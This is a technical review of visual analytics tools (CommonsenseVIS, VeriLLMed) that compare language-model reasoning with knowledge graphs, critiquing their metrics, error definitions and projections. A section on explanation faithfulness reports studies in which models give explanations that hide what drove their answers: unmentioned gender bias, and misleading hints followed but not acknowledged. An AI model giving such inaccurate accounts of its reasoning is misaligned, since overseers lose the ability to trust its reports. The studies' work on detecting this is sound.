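Wang and colleagues also tested whether ConceptNet was a suitable source. A natural language processing specialist at a technology company, who was not a co-author, examined 100 questions chosen at random from the 1,221. He judged that the paths the system found accurately covered the commonsense knowledge needed to answer 91 of them.

Allowing for sampling error alone, about 84% to 95% of the questions have an adequate reference, so roughly 60 to 200 in the full set may not. Only one person judged the references, so agreement between judges could not be measured.

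Wang and colleagues describe two failures of different kinds. In one, the question was what the potato might be the official vegetable of, and the system found no connection between "potato" and the correct answer, "Maryland". This is odd, because every CommonsenseQA question began as a ConceptNet triplet that contained its answer. Either the triplet behind this question used a different concept, or the system failed to retrieve a link that existed, perhaps because it used a different version of the graph.

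The other question asks which city has the newest baseball stadium. ConceptNet links baseball stadiums to several places, including the correct answer, Phoenix, but doesn't record which stadium is newest. The expert counted this as a failure because the paths didn't distinguish the answer from the alternatives. By that standard, an AtLocation link between air conditioning and a house isn't enough either. The result could depend heavily on how strictly he applied this standard to the other 98 questions, since the dataset's design gives most of the wrong options the same relation as the right one. A harder test would also have shown him paths to wrong options, without saying which option was correct.

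The larger problem is that CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet. Talmor and colleagues filtered the graph down to 236,208 triplets with 22 relation types, and crowd workers wrote questions around those triplets. This procedure nearly guarantees a high score. The score supports using ConceptNet to inspect a model on CommonsenseQA, which is all Wang and colleagues needed for their demonstration. But it is poor evidence about questions a developer collects from users, because those questions weren't written around triplets.

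Wang and colleagues also report that ConceptNet includes over 98% of the words in CommonsenseQA questions. Covering the words is much weaker than covering the facts, because a graph can have nodes for "newest", "baseball" and "stadium" but lack the fact that connects them.

They recognise that ConceptNet has little knowledge about time and few inferences from events, and they recommend choosing a graph to suit the benchmark. For Social IQA, a set of questions about social situations, they suggest ATOMIC, a graph of the causes and effects of everyday events. But Social IQA's designers built it from ATOMIC, so checking ATOMIC's coverage of it would have the same flaw. A developer with other data would need to repeat the check on a sample of that data.

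### The medical graph

VeriLLMed's questions come from MedQA, a collection of 61,097 medical licensing exam questions. Xiang and colleagues kept the 530 (under 1%) that centre on diseases and symptoms and ask for a diagnosis. This selection favours questions that the graph can represent.

VeriLLMed's knowledge graph is the integrative Biomedical Knowledge Hub (iBKH). Su, Hou and colleagues assembled it from 18 sources and used it to look for existing drugs that might treat Alzheimer's disease (*Biomedical discovery through the integrative biomedical knowledge hub (iBKH)*, 2023). Of its 2,384,501 nodes, 87% are molecules. VeriLLMed mainly uses the 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms, which together make up less than 1% of the total.

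Only three relation types join these nodes. One disease can be a kind of another ("is a", which Xiang and colleagues call "parent-of"), two diseases can resemble each other, and a disease can present a symptom. The "presents" relation doesn't distinguish hallmark signs from occasional complaints. Many of the details a doctor would use, such as a blood test, the patient's age or the order in which symptoms appeared, are neither diseases nor symptoms. If a diagnosis depends on one of these details, this part of the graph probably has no node for it.

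The disease–symptom links come partly from Hetionet and the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, which were both built to find new uses for drugs. Links good enough to suggest candidate drugs may not be complete enough for judging a diagnosis.

Figures for iBKH also differ between versions. The project's code repository, wcm-wanglab's *integrative Biomedical Knowledge Hub (iBKH)*, lists 17 databases and 86 relation types, whereas the paper lists 18 and 45. Su and colleagues excluded one source from the public version because its licence forbids redistribution, which probably explains the difference in databases but not in relation types. A developer who wants to reproduce an analysis should record which version it used.

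### Matching symptoms and diseases

Clinical questions rarely use the graph's own names, so word matching of the kind in CommonsenseVIS would miss a lot. Xiang and colleagues use a language model to list the diseases and symptoms in each question and its answer options, then match each one in three stages:

1. If a node has exactly the same name, the system chooses it.
2. If not, the system converts the phrase and the node names into embeddings, using a model trained on medical text. It chooses the most similar node if the cosine similarity is at least 0.9.
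3. If no node is that similar, a language model chooses among the closest candidates after reading the question and the options.

They adapted this procedure from *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which used a different graph, PrimeKG, to produce training data for medical models. In one *MedReason* example, a patient has difficulty walking, a broad-based gait and swelling of both optic discs, and the diagnosis is medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The first two findings have nodes with the same names. The third becomes "Abnormality of the optic disc", which leaves out the swelling and the fact that it affected both eyes.

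Wu and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.85. Xiang and colleagues raised it because many medical concepts, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, are similar but not equivalent. The higher threshold sends more phrases to the language model in the third stage rather than leaving them unmatched. Wu and colleagues' prompt lets the model answer that no candidate is suitable. Xiang and colleagues don't mention such an option, and without one, a symptom missing from the graph would still be matched to some node.

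Another risk is treating absent findings as present. Examination questions often mention that a patient has no fever, for example, to rule out a condition. Wu and colleagues prompt the model to extract all medical entities from the text, with no instruction about negation. A system that did the same would list "fever" as a concept and search for paths from it.

Neither study reports how often its matching chose the right node. Even a low error rate would add up, because one case contains many findings. If each match had a 95% chance of being right and errors were independent, all the matches in a case with eight findings would be right only 66% of the time. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous phrases may cause errors and propose letting users correct low-confidence matches.

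### Paths to the diagnosis

After matching, VeriLLMed searches for the shortest directed paths from each concept to the correct diagnosis. In iBKH, "presents" links run from disease to symptom, the reverse of how a doctor reasons. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat "presents" and "resembles" as two-way links when testing whether one concept can lead to another, and keep the direction only for "parent-of".

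In the medulloblastoma case, Wu and colleagues found a path from difficulty walking through ataxia (poor coordination of movement) to the tumour. The intermediate step makes the path informative, but a shortest-path search would discard this path if the graph also linked difficulty walking directly to medulloblastoma. Wu and colleagues prefer short paths because they want concise explanations. This preference is a drawback in a tool that checks reasoning, because a model that takes a longer and better path may not match the reference.

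Gaps in the graph affect the two systems differently. If a link is missing in ConceptNet, the two-hop limit often means that CommonsenseVIS finds nothing, and the developer can see that. VeriLLMed has no stated limit, so it may find an indirect path instead. Suppose a disease causes fever but iBKH has no link between them. The search could go from fever to another disease with that symptom, and then to the correct disease through "resembles". No doctor would reason that way, even though every link in the path is in the graph.

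The reference also treats findings one at a time. Each path starts from a single concept, and the system pools the paths it keeps. A diagnosis often depends on a combination of findings, such as fever with a particular rash, when neither would be enough alone. Pooled paths can show that both findings are connected to the disease, but not that the doctor needed both. Attribution scores for single words have much the same limitation.

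Xiang and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. A case may have several valid lines of reasoning, and if the graph lacks one, the system can overlook concepts that the model should have used. Incomplete or outdated relations can also distort the system's checks on the model's individual steps. A model that has learned a recent medical finding could appear wrong because the graph is old. They suggest adding alternative paths, updating the sources, and asking experts to verify sensitive cases.

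### A language model as part of the standard

The last step is pruning. There may be many shortest paths between a symptom and a disease, so a language model reads the question and removes the ones that don't fit the case. This deals with a problem that KagNet's scores can't, because the model takes the question into account. Xiang and colleagues point out that pruning never adds or changes a link, so the model can't invent a medical fact at this stage.

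The language model that prunes the paths can still discard one it should keep, and it has already influenced the reference twice, by listing the concepts and by choosing nodes in the third stage of matching. The only general-purpose language model that Xiang and colleagues name is GPT-5-mini, which is also the model under inspection. If GPT-5-mini also helps build the reference, its errors could carry over. A model that always associates itching with skin disease might miss a liver disease in the diagnosis and also prune the path that links itching to the liver. The reference would then lack the concept that could have exposed the error. A separate model would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

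The pruning model also works backwards from the answer, since every path it receives ends at the correct diagnosis. It can favour paths that look convincing in hindsight, even if they would not have helped someone who didn't know the answer. Wu and colleagues go further and include the correct answer in their prompts for matching, pruning and writing explanations. In the explanation prompt, they instruct GPT-4o to reason as if it had not seen the answer.

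The checks on the results barely test the paths themselves. Of 9,595 MedQA training questions, 8,528 had usable concepts in both the question and the answer. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation for each of these and tried to answer the question from that explanation alone, which it did correctly for 8,016. Across all seven datasets, the same two checks reduced 55,071 questions to 45,725 and then to 32,682. An explanation could pass without using the graph, because the prompt allowed GPT-4o to ignore the paths if none seemed relevant, and the explanation ended with a conclusion that stated an answer. The figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how well the graph covers medical questions.

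A model can also reach the right answer while getting intermediate facts wrong. Wu and colleagues present a diabetes case in which their trained model correctly recommends dapagliflozin, and they label its reasoning accurate. Yet the model describes dapagliflozin as a DPP-4 inhibitor, when it is an SGLT2 inhibitor. It also misclassifies semaglutide and sitagliptin.

Doctors from seven specialties generally preferred Wu and colleagues' explanations to those from another dataset, in a comparison using more than 25 questions per specialty. But they were judging prose that GPT-4o had written with the paths as guidance. VeriLLMed uses bare paths from a different graph, so the doctors' preference doesn't apply to its references. Clinicians could test those more directly by examining a random sample of the 530 reference graphs and marking wrong matches, irrelevant paths and missing lines of reasoning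 separately.

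## Comparing the model's behaviour with the knowledge graph

A tool that has a reference for each question can look for places where the model departed from the reference. CommonsenseVIS does this with concept overlap and a relation test, and VeriLLMed does it by comparing paths.

### Concept overlap

CommonsenseVIS compares two sets of concepts for each question. The set $S$ contains the model concepts, the words with large positive SHAP scores. The set $G$ contains the concepts from the question that belong to the reference graph. The system reports the overlap between the sets as a ratio from 0 to 1 and lists the concepts in $G$ that are missing from $S$.

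Wang and colleagues don't state how high a score has to be to count as large, or which total they divide the overlap by. To see why both choices matter, suppose that eight of the words and phrases in the air-conditioning question have the invented scores below, and that the rest score close to zero.

| Word or phrase | Score for "movie theatre" | In the graph's set $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| air conditioning | 0.20 | Yes |
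| where | 0.12 | No |
| while | 0.08 | No |
| watch | 0.06 | Yes |
| Saturday | 0.04 | No |
| want | 0.03 | Yes |
| man | 0.02 | Yes |
| game | −0.01 | Yes |

With a cutoff of 0.05, $S$ contains "air conditioning", "where", "while" and "watch". Two of these are also in $G$. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, define three ratios for this kind of comparison, each with a different denominator:

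$$\text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} = \frac{2}{5}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|} = \frac{2}{4}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} = \frac{2}{7}$$

Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the reference concepts that the model used. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the model's concepts that are in the reference. Intersection over union (IoU) divides by the number of concepts in either set, so extra concepts and missing ones both lower it. Changing the cutoff gives these results:

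| Cutoff | Concepts in $S$ | Also in $G$ | GTC | SC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

GTC rises from 0.20 to 0.80 as the cutoff falls, although the model has not changed. Half of the gain between cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.01 comes from "man", which has nothing to do with the answer, and half from "want". The model misses "game" at every cutoff. Because GTC weights every concept equally, the list of missed concepts is more informative than the ratio.

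The ratio also needs a baseline. A model that chose four of the eight words and phrases at random would cover half of $G$ on average, so a GTC of 0.40 is slightly worse than chance. The scores at the other two cutoffs are also slightly below chance, where random choices would average 0.25 and 0.88. Without this comparison, a developer could take 0.80 as a sign that the model had understood the question.

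One of the study's cases suggests that Wang and colleagues divide by the size of $G$. An expert found a group of questions with high overlap even though the most frequent model concepts were words such as "a", "the", "to" and "you". The graph's set excludes these stop words, so dividing by the size of $S$ would probably have given a low ratio. If they do divide by the size of $G$, a model that gave every word a high score would have perfect overlap.

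When the answer is wrong, the two sets also concern different answers. In this example, the scores are for "movie theatre" and the reference paths lead to "house", so "air conditioning" counts as agreement even though it helped produce the error.

### Comparison with evidence marked by people

Boggust and colleagues compared attributions with evidence that people had marked, such as the outline of an object in a photograph or the sentences about aroma in a beer review. They combined the three ratios with the correctness of the prediction to define eight patterns:

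| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

In one "sufficient context" case, an image model correctly recognised a snowmobile but relied on the rider's helmet. A "confuser" is a wrong prediction based on the evidence that people had marked. If CommonsenseVIS reports only GTC, it can't distinguish a model that used only the right concepts from one that also used many irrelevant words.

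Boggust and colleagues also tried several cutoffs. For some images they kept the five features with the highest positive scores, and for others the pixels scoring more than one standard deviation above the mean. For the beer reviews, they added words in order of importance until the model made its original prediction with 85% confidence from those words alone. This last method ties the cutoff to the model's behaviour, but it needs extra model runs, and a short question reduced to a few words may no longer make sense.

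Having people mark the evidence for each example avoids the problem of a graph that includes "man" just because it has a path to "house", but people can make mistakes too. A researcher who used *Shared Interest* to re-examine beer reviews found incomplete or incorrect annotations that he had missed in his original analysis. Confusers can also reveal doubtful labels, such as "moped" for a photograph that the model classified as a "motor scooter". A participant in the CommonsenseVIS study found a similar case, in which the model's answer for where seaweed comes from was "sea" and the dataset's was "ocean". High overlap with a wrong answer can therefore indicate a fault in the question.

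The patterns are most useful when a developer counts them. A dermatologist spent 30 minutes examining a melanoma classifier with *Shared Interest* and tolerated a few predictions based on the surrounding skin or on artefacts in the image, but after seeing how many there were, said they would discard the model. This is one person's judgement of one classifier, but it shows how grouping cases can lead to a different conclusion than looking at single examples.

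### The linear relation test

Overlap doesn't reveal whether the model connected the concepts, so CommonsenseVIS has a separate test for relations. It places the embeddings of $N$ questions in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the embeddings of their correct answers in the rows of $Y$. It then looks for a matrix $W$ that moves the questions as close as possible to their answers:

$$\underset{W}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lVert XW - Y \rVert_2$$

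The system fits $W$ only on the questions the model answered correctly, then applies it to all the questions. Wang and colleagues reason that if the model has learned a relation, the transformed questions should land near their answers. The user judges this by eye from two scatter plots. The test needs the model's embeddings, so it isn't a black-box method.

A more basic problem is that $W$ may fit the correct answers too easily. If two questions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of their answers will fit perfectly, whatever those answers are. The same can happen whenever there are no more questions than embedding dimensions.

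This may apply to CommonsenseVIS. The model, a version of T5-large with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, answered about 867 of the 1,221 test questions correctly. If Wang and colleagues fitted $W$ to only the correctly answered questions, without further constraints, it could probably have matched every answer exactly, even if the answers had been shuffled. Wrong answers would then stand out simply because the fit had excluded them. One expert saw a group of outliers among the questions about causes, almost all of them answered wrongly, and took this as a sign that the model hadn't learned the relation well.

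A better test would fit $W$ on some of the correctly answered questions and test it on the rest. The tool could then count how often the transformed question is closer to the correct answer than to the other four options, and repeat the test with shuffled answers as a baseline. It should also fit a separate matrix for each relation. CommonsenseVIS appears to use a single matrix for all relations, and nearly half the questions in CommonsenseQA are about locations, so a poor result for causes might only mean that $W$ mostly reflects locations.

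Even a well-designed linear test can miss knowledge. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for linear maps for 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. They built each map from eight examples, using derivatives to approximate how the model (mainly GPT-J) turns its representation of "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". They also added a constant vector, which CommonsenseVIS doesn't do, and found that leaving out either the map or the vector made the approximation much worse.

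In 48% of the relations, the maps reproduced the model's output for most new subjects. For other relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, they often failed. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model had answered correctly, so these failures show that a model can recall facts correctly without encoding the relation in this linear form. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

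Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to try to change the model's answers. They ran a map backwards to find the change in the representation of "Miles Davis" that should make the model answer "guitar", then made that change and checked the answer. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the map has to predict the effect of a change inside the model.

A good fit may also have little to do with the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that linear maps matched the answers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, 87.5% of the time for the capitals of countries but only 7.5% for people's fathers. They compared the maps with the model's answers, right or wrong, so the low figure doesn't show that the model knew the fathers. To predict which relations would have good maps without using the relations,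 they gave the model prompts of the form "Russia is known for" and measured how prominent the relation's answer was in the model's internal representation of the subject. Across 28 relations, this measure correlated with the success of the maps at 0.74.

The number of possible answers also matters. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university a person attended, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. They compared only the first token, so a map could often match the model without identifying the right university. Similarly, location questions in CommonsenseVIS might land near their answers partly because many of those answers are common places with similar embeddings.

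### Missing, relation and branch errors

VeriLLMed compares paths step by step, using a test called reachability. One concept can reach another if the graph contains a route of any length between them. The route can follow "presents" and "resembles" links in either direction, but "parent-of" links only from a general disease to a more specific one.

Xiang and colleagues use this test to define three types of error, which a graph with five concepts can illustrate. Suppose that a patient has a swollen joint and tophi, which are deposits of uric acid crystals under the skin. The correct diagnosis is gout, but the model writes the path joint swelling → arthritis → septic arthritis. The graph has four links:

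- arthritis is the parent of gout
- arthritis is the parent of septic arthritis
- gout presents joint swelling
- gout presents tophi

| Error | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A reference concept is absent from the model's path. It can reach the correct diagnosis but not the model's diagnosis. | Tophi |
| Relation | The model steps from A to B, but A can't reach B. | Joint swelling → arthritis |
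| Branch | The model steps from A to B. A can reach the correct diagnosis, but B can't. | Arthritis → septic arthritis |

The missing error and the branch error are useful here, because tophi are the clue that points to gout and the model went wrong when it chose septic arthritis. The relation error is misleading, because it is sensible to think of arthritis when a joint is swollen. This step fails the test because "parent-of" links don't allow a route from gout back up to arthritis.

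Septic arthritis also causes joint swelling, so a developer might add that link to improve the graph. The link creates a path from tophi through gout and joint swelling to septic arthritis, the model's diagnosis. The missing error disappears because tophi are now connected to the diagnosis, and the branch error disappears because septic arthritis is now connected to gout through joint swelling. Only the misleading relation error remains, so the more complete graph makes the test worse.

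Two-way links cause this leniency because any two diseases that share a symptom can reach each other. With no limit on path length, this leniency spreads across long chains of diseases and symptoms. A step that follows only two-way links can never be a branch error, because the model can always go back the way it came. Limiting paths to two links would restore the missing error in the example but not the branch error. Limiting them to one link would restore both, but would also reject correct reasoning that skips an intermediate concept.

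A missing error can occur only when the diagnosis is wrong, because no concept can both reach and fail to reach the same diagnosis. A model that overlooked tophi but guessed gout correctly would have no missing errors. Xiang and colleagues' written definition of a branch error also requires a valid route from A to B, but their formula for counting these errors omits that condition, so one step can count as both a relation error and a branch error.

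The study's two main cases are hard to reconcile with these definitions. In the first, an expert found that the model often left out fever when it wrongly diagnosed an infection. For this to be a missing error, the graph must have no route of any length from fever to that infection, even though fever is a common symptom of infections. In the second, the model made relation errors by moving from itching to skin disorders, many of which cause itching. Unless the software applies a stricter test than the published one, gaps in the graph probably account for many of these errors. The model may still overdiagnose infections and skin disorders, but the error labels don't show why.

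### Whether the written path reflects the model's reasoning

The three error types describe how GPT-5-mini reached a diagnosis only if its written path is faithful. VeriLLMed does not separately check whether the concepts in the path influenced the diagnosis.

Attribution methods can provide such a check. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure faithfulness by comparing two quantities for each concept in a question. One is its effect on the model's answers when a second language model rewrites the question to change that concept. The other is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score for a question $x$ is the correlation between them:

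$$F(x) = \operatorname{corr}\bigl(\text{effects on the answer},\ \text{effects implied by the explanations}\bigr)$$

In one example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and still preferred the woman in 70% after the two candidates swapped genders. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. The researchers also found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced answers to medical questions.

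The evidence closest to VeriLLMed comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, the benchmark that VeriLLMed also uses. For each step in a model's explanation, the researchers blanked out the corresponding part of the question and ran the model again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that the study was small and limited to multiple-choice questions, though the second limitation matters less here because VeriLLMed's questions are multiple-choice too.

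*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) found a higher figure with six other models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and removing one of these concepts from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones).

These percentages probably understate how much of the cited evidence the models used, because removing one concept at a time misses redundant clues, as leave-one-out scores do. This could also explain the lower figure for correct answers, since several clues often support the right diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be using shortcuts and justifying them afterwards, but their test can't distinguish these explanations.

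Misleading hints provide clearer evidence. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, so the hint clearly influenced many of these answers. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. However, hints cover only one kind of unfaithfulness, and *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

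In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks, changing clinical details to see whether the models' reasoning reflected the changes. In one example, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", but the model continued to write about the acute form and gave the same answer. Among the models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such tests.

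Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so an unchanged answer isn't an error in itself. It is more worrying that the reasoning didn't reflect the edit. Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the written reasoning barely affected accuracy, although the models still had the question and may have solved it again. Most of the models were small and open, so the exact figure may not apply to GPT-5-mini.

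Written explanations can also vary from one run to the next. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that two runs of the same model shared only about 3% to 14% of their cited concepts on average, though the answers were much more consistent. Some of this variation may come from different wording, which VeriLLMed would reduce by matching phrases to graph nodes. Still, a concept missing from one run's path could easily appear in the next. Xiang and colleagues don't report whether their error counts stay the same when they run the model again.

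None of these studies tested paths written as concepts joined by relations, so VeriLLMed's paths could be more faithful than ordinary explanations. Its developers could test this by removing concepts from the medical questions. If a path doesn't mention fever but removing "fever" from the question changes the diagnosis, the model used fever and the missing error is false. If the diagnosis stays the same, the result is less conclusive because the other symptoms may have been enough.

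### How much agreement proves

High overlap with the graph is useful evidence that the model knows a relation only if it is more common when the model knows the relation than when it doesn't. Suppose that overlap is high for 80% of the questions where the model knows the relation, and for 60% of those where it doesn't. A developer who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model knew the relation should raise that estimate only to 57% after seeing high overlap.

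Neither study measured these rates, but the cases in the CommonsenseVIS study suggest that overlap isn't very informative. The model got most questions in one group about causes wrong, even though overlap was high. Three groups of location questions had similar overlap but different accuracy. In another group, both overlap and accuracy were high, and an expert concluded from it that the model had learned locations in the context of offices and rooms, where it answered 90% and 89% of questions correctly. The accuracy supports that conclusion better than the overlap does, but the accuracy could partly reflect associations between words such as "office" and "desk drawer".

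Disagreement with the knowledge graph doesn't prove that the model is at fault. A model could diagnose gout from a high level of uric acid in the blood, which is good evidence but is a test result rather than a disease or symptom. If VeriLLMed matched that result to the wrong node, it could report a relation error even though the model's reasoning was sound. In CommonsenseVIS, low overlap might mean only that the model had ignored "man" and "want".

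A developer can test a specific disagreement between the model and the knowledge graph. If the model isn't using the word "game", replacing "the game" with "a film" should leave its answer unchanged. An overlap ratio of 0.80 doesn't show which words to replace.

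## Showing results for the dataset, a group and a single example

CommonsenseVIS shows highlights, an overlap ratio and whether the model answered correctly for every question. Its linked global, subset and instance views help a developer decide which questions to read.

The expert found the air-conditioning question in four steps. He clicked on AtLocation and saw a dense patch of wrong answers at the lower left of the map. He drew a loop around it, and the subset view divided the selected questions into three clusters. He clicked on the cluster with the lowest accuracy, which loaded its questions into the instance view, and then filtered out the correct answers. Several of the remaining questions, including the air-conditioning one, involved films.

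### The views in CommonsenseVIS

The global view has two scatter plots, one for the questions and one for their correct answers. A projection method called UMAP places dots close together if the model gives them similar embeddings. The user can colour the dots by correctness or by relation, and zoom in where dots overlap. A column between the plots has one bar for each relation. A bar's height represents how common the relation is, and the length of its green part represents the model's accuracy.

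Wang and colleagues also considered a grouped bar chart, with a green bar for accuracy beside a blue one for frequency. One expert found it confusing to compare bars that measured different things, and another thought the single bar showed each relation's share of the dataset more clearly. The chosen design sorts relations by frequency, so a rare relation with low accuracy is easy to overlook. The bars also have no error margins. If a relation had only ten questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would get at least five wrong about 15% of the time.

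The subset view clusters the selected questions by their text, by their question concepts and by their answers. Each cluster has a glyph, a small composite chart with bars at the top for accuracy and concept overlap. Below the bars, the glyph shows the ConceptNet concepts that the model most often missed and the words it most often relied on. Lines join clusters that share questions, and thicker lines mean more shared questions.

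Wang and colleagues first tried a word cloud for the concepts, but it took up too much space and mixed the model's concepts with ConceptNet's, and users preferred to read plain words. In the final design, the lines become hard to follow when there are more than five clusters, and the user has to scroll sideways. Hovering over one cluster hides the lines that don't belong to it. Participants gave this view 3.2 out of 5 for ease of understanding.

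The clusters are based on Numberbatch, a set of word embeddings built partly from ConceptNet, rather than on the model's own embeddings. Questions that are close together on the map can therefore fall into different clusters. Because the clusters don't depend on the model, a developer could use the same ones to compare two models, but a cluster with low accuracy isn't necessarily a group of questions that the model treats alike.

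In the instance view, users can page through questions with their highlighted words and answer options. Clicking part of an accuracy bar shows only the questions the model got right or only those it got wrong, and a histogram shows the words that most often influenced the model's answers. The view doesn't include the model's score for each option, so a near miss looks the same as a confident error. Wang and colleagues plan to add these scores.

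Users can enter words or patterns in a search box, such as "many" followed by a noun, to test whether an observation holds beyond the selected patch. One expert searched for "office" and "room" and got the model's accuracy on all matching location questions. The expert who suspected a problem with films searched for "movie" but used the results to collect wrong answers. Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy on all "movie" questions, which would have been a better test of his suspicion.

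### The views in VeriLLMed

VeriLLMed first shows the model's accuracy and the number of missing, relation and branch errors. Choosing an error type filters the next view, a map of medical concepts rather than questions. To make the map, node2vec gives each concept a vector that reflects its neighbours in the knowledge graph, and t-SNE projects the vectors into two dimensions. A heatmap marks regions with many errors, and a slider controls how many of the most error-prone concepts appear.

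The heatmap shows total errors rather than error rates, so a common symptom such as fever could produce a bright region simply because it appears in many questions. The overview partly corrects for this by displaying the accuracy of the region the user selects. In the fever case, accuracy was 75.8% in the selected region and 81.5% overall. But the expert had picked the region because it contained many errors, so its accuracy was likely to be somewhat lower anyway.

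The selected concepts then appear as circular glyphs. The left half of the outer ring shows how often a concept occurs in the reference paths, and the right half shows how often it occurs in the model's paths. Magenta marks erroneous reasoning and grey marks the rest. Coloured sectors inside the ring represent the three error types. A sector's radius grows with the number of errors, so twice as many errors can look like four times as many. Clicking a glyph shows the links to and from that concept.

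Xiang and colleagues considered a matrix instead, with a row for the start of each reasoning step and a column for its end. They rejected it because diagnoses involve too many concepts to fit. The matrix also made it hard to compare the correct and incorrect concepts that follow a given one, and it obscured how those concepts are related in the knowledge graph. The glyphs also get crowded as the dataset grows. Users can hide glyphs with few errors, but this also hides concepts the model handles well, which a developer would need for comparison.

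An error-flow diagram summarises what went wrong across cases for a selected concept. For relation and branch errors, bands run from the selected concept on the left, through the concepts the model moved to, to their counterparts from the reference paths on the right. Wider bands represent more cases. For missing errors, the diagram compares the wrong diagnoses with the correct ones. An alternative design put the selected concept in the centre, with errors on one side and references on the other, but users couldn't easily match each error with its reference.

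A language model sorts the concepts in this diagram into categories and writes a summary of how the two sides differ. The expert investigating fever relied on these categories when he noticed that infectious diseases dominated the wrong answers. A user can open a category to check its contents, but a developer without medical training may not recognise a bad grouping. The user moves from the diagram to a list of cases and then to the full paths for one case, where dashed outlines mark concepts that the question didn't mention.

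### What distances on the maps mean

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of how researchers use projections, reports earlier findings that UMAP and t-SNE are the most appropriate methods for identifying clusters. It also repeats a long-standing warning against treating the distance between two clusters in the projection as their distance in the original data.

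The way UMAP builds a map helps explain the warning. As Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026), in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, describe it, UMAP links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The link from point $i$ to neighbour $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The scale $\sigma_i$ makes the weights from $i$ add up to $\log_2 k$. UMAP then combines the weights in the two directions and moves the points in two dimensions until strongly linked points are close together. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so an unusual question can have as strong a link to its nearest neighbour as a question in a dense group. The minimum spacing set for linked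 points can also make the same group look tight or loose.

For t-SNE, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a map can't always reveal how well separated the original clusters were. The method converts the distances from each point into shares:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the shares stay the same and t-SNE can draw exactly the same map. Suppose that points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 3 units apart. The silhouette score, which measures separation on a scale from −1 to 1, is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44 and lowers the score to 0.04, so the map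 can still show clusters that have almost disappeared from the data.

Bergam and colleagues used measurements of 2,638 cells to produce a second dataset with much weaker clusters but a nearly indistinguishable t-SNE map. The order of each point's neighbours didn't change, so a t-SNE map can place the right concepts next to each other and still exaggerate the gaps between groups. They also found that adding one point could stop the map from showing two clusters, and that distant outliers often appeared inside a cluster. Some of these examples are deliberately extreme, but the outlier problem also appeared in ordinary datasets.

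In VeriLLMed's itching case, the expert saw that the model's paths ran from itching to a distant region of skin diseases, while the reference paths stayed nearby, and took this as evidence of a bias. But distance on a t-SNE map isn't reliable evidence of that. It is also odd for itching to be far from skin diseases, so the gap may come from the knowledge graph or the projection instead of the model. Counting the links between the concepts or comparing their original vectors would be a better check.

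Running a projection several times can expose some unreliable patterns, because both methods usually involve randomness. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change between runs on some datasets. On others, the projection is very stable but reflects noise, so a repeated pattern may still be false. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends testing any insight from a UMAP plot by experiment. For a language model, that could mean running the model on new questions of the same kind.

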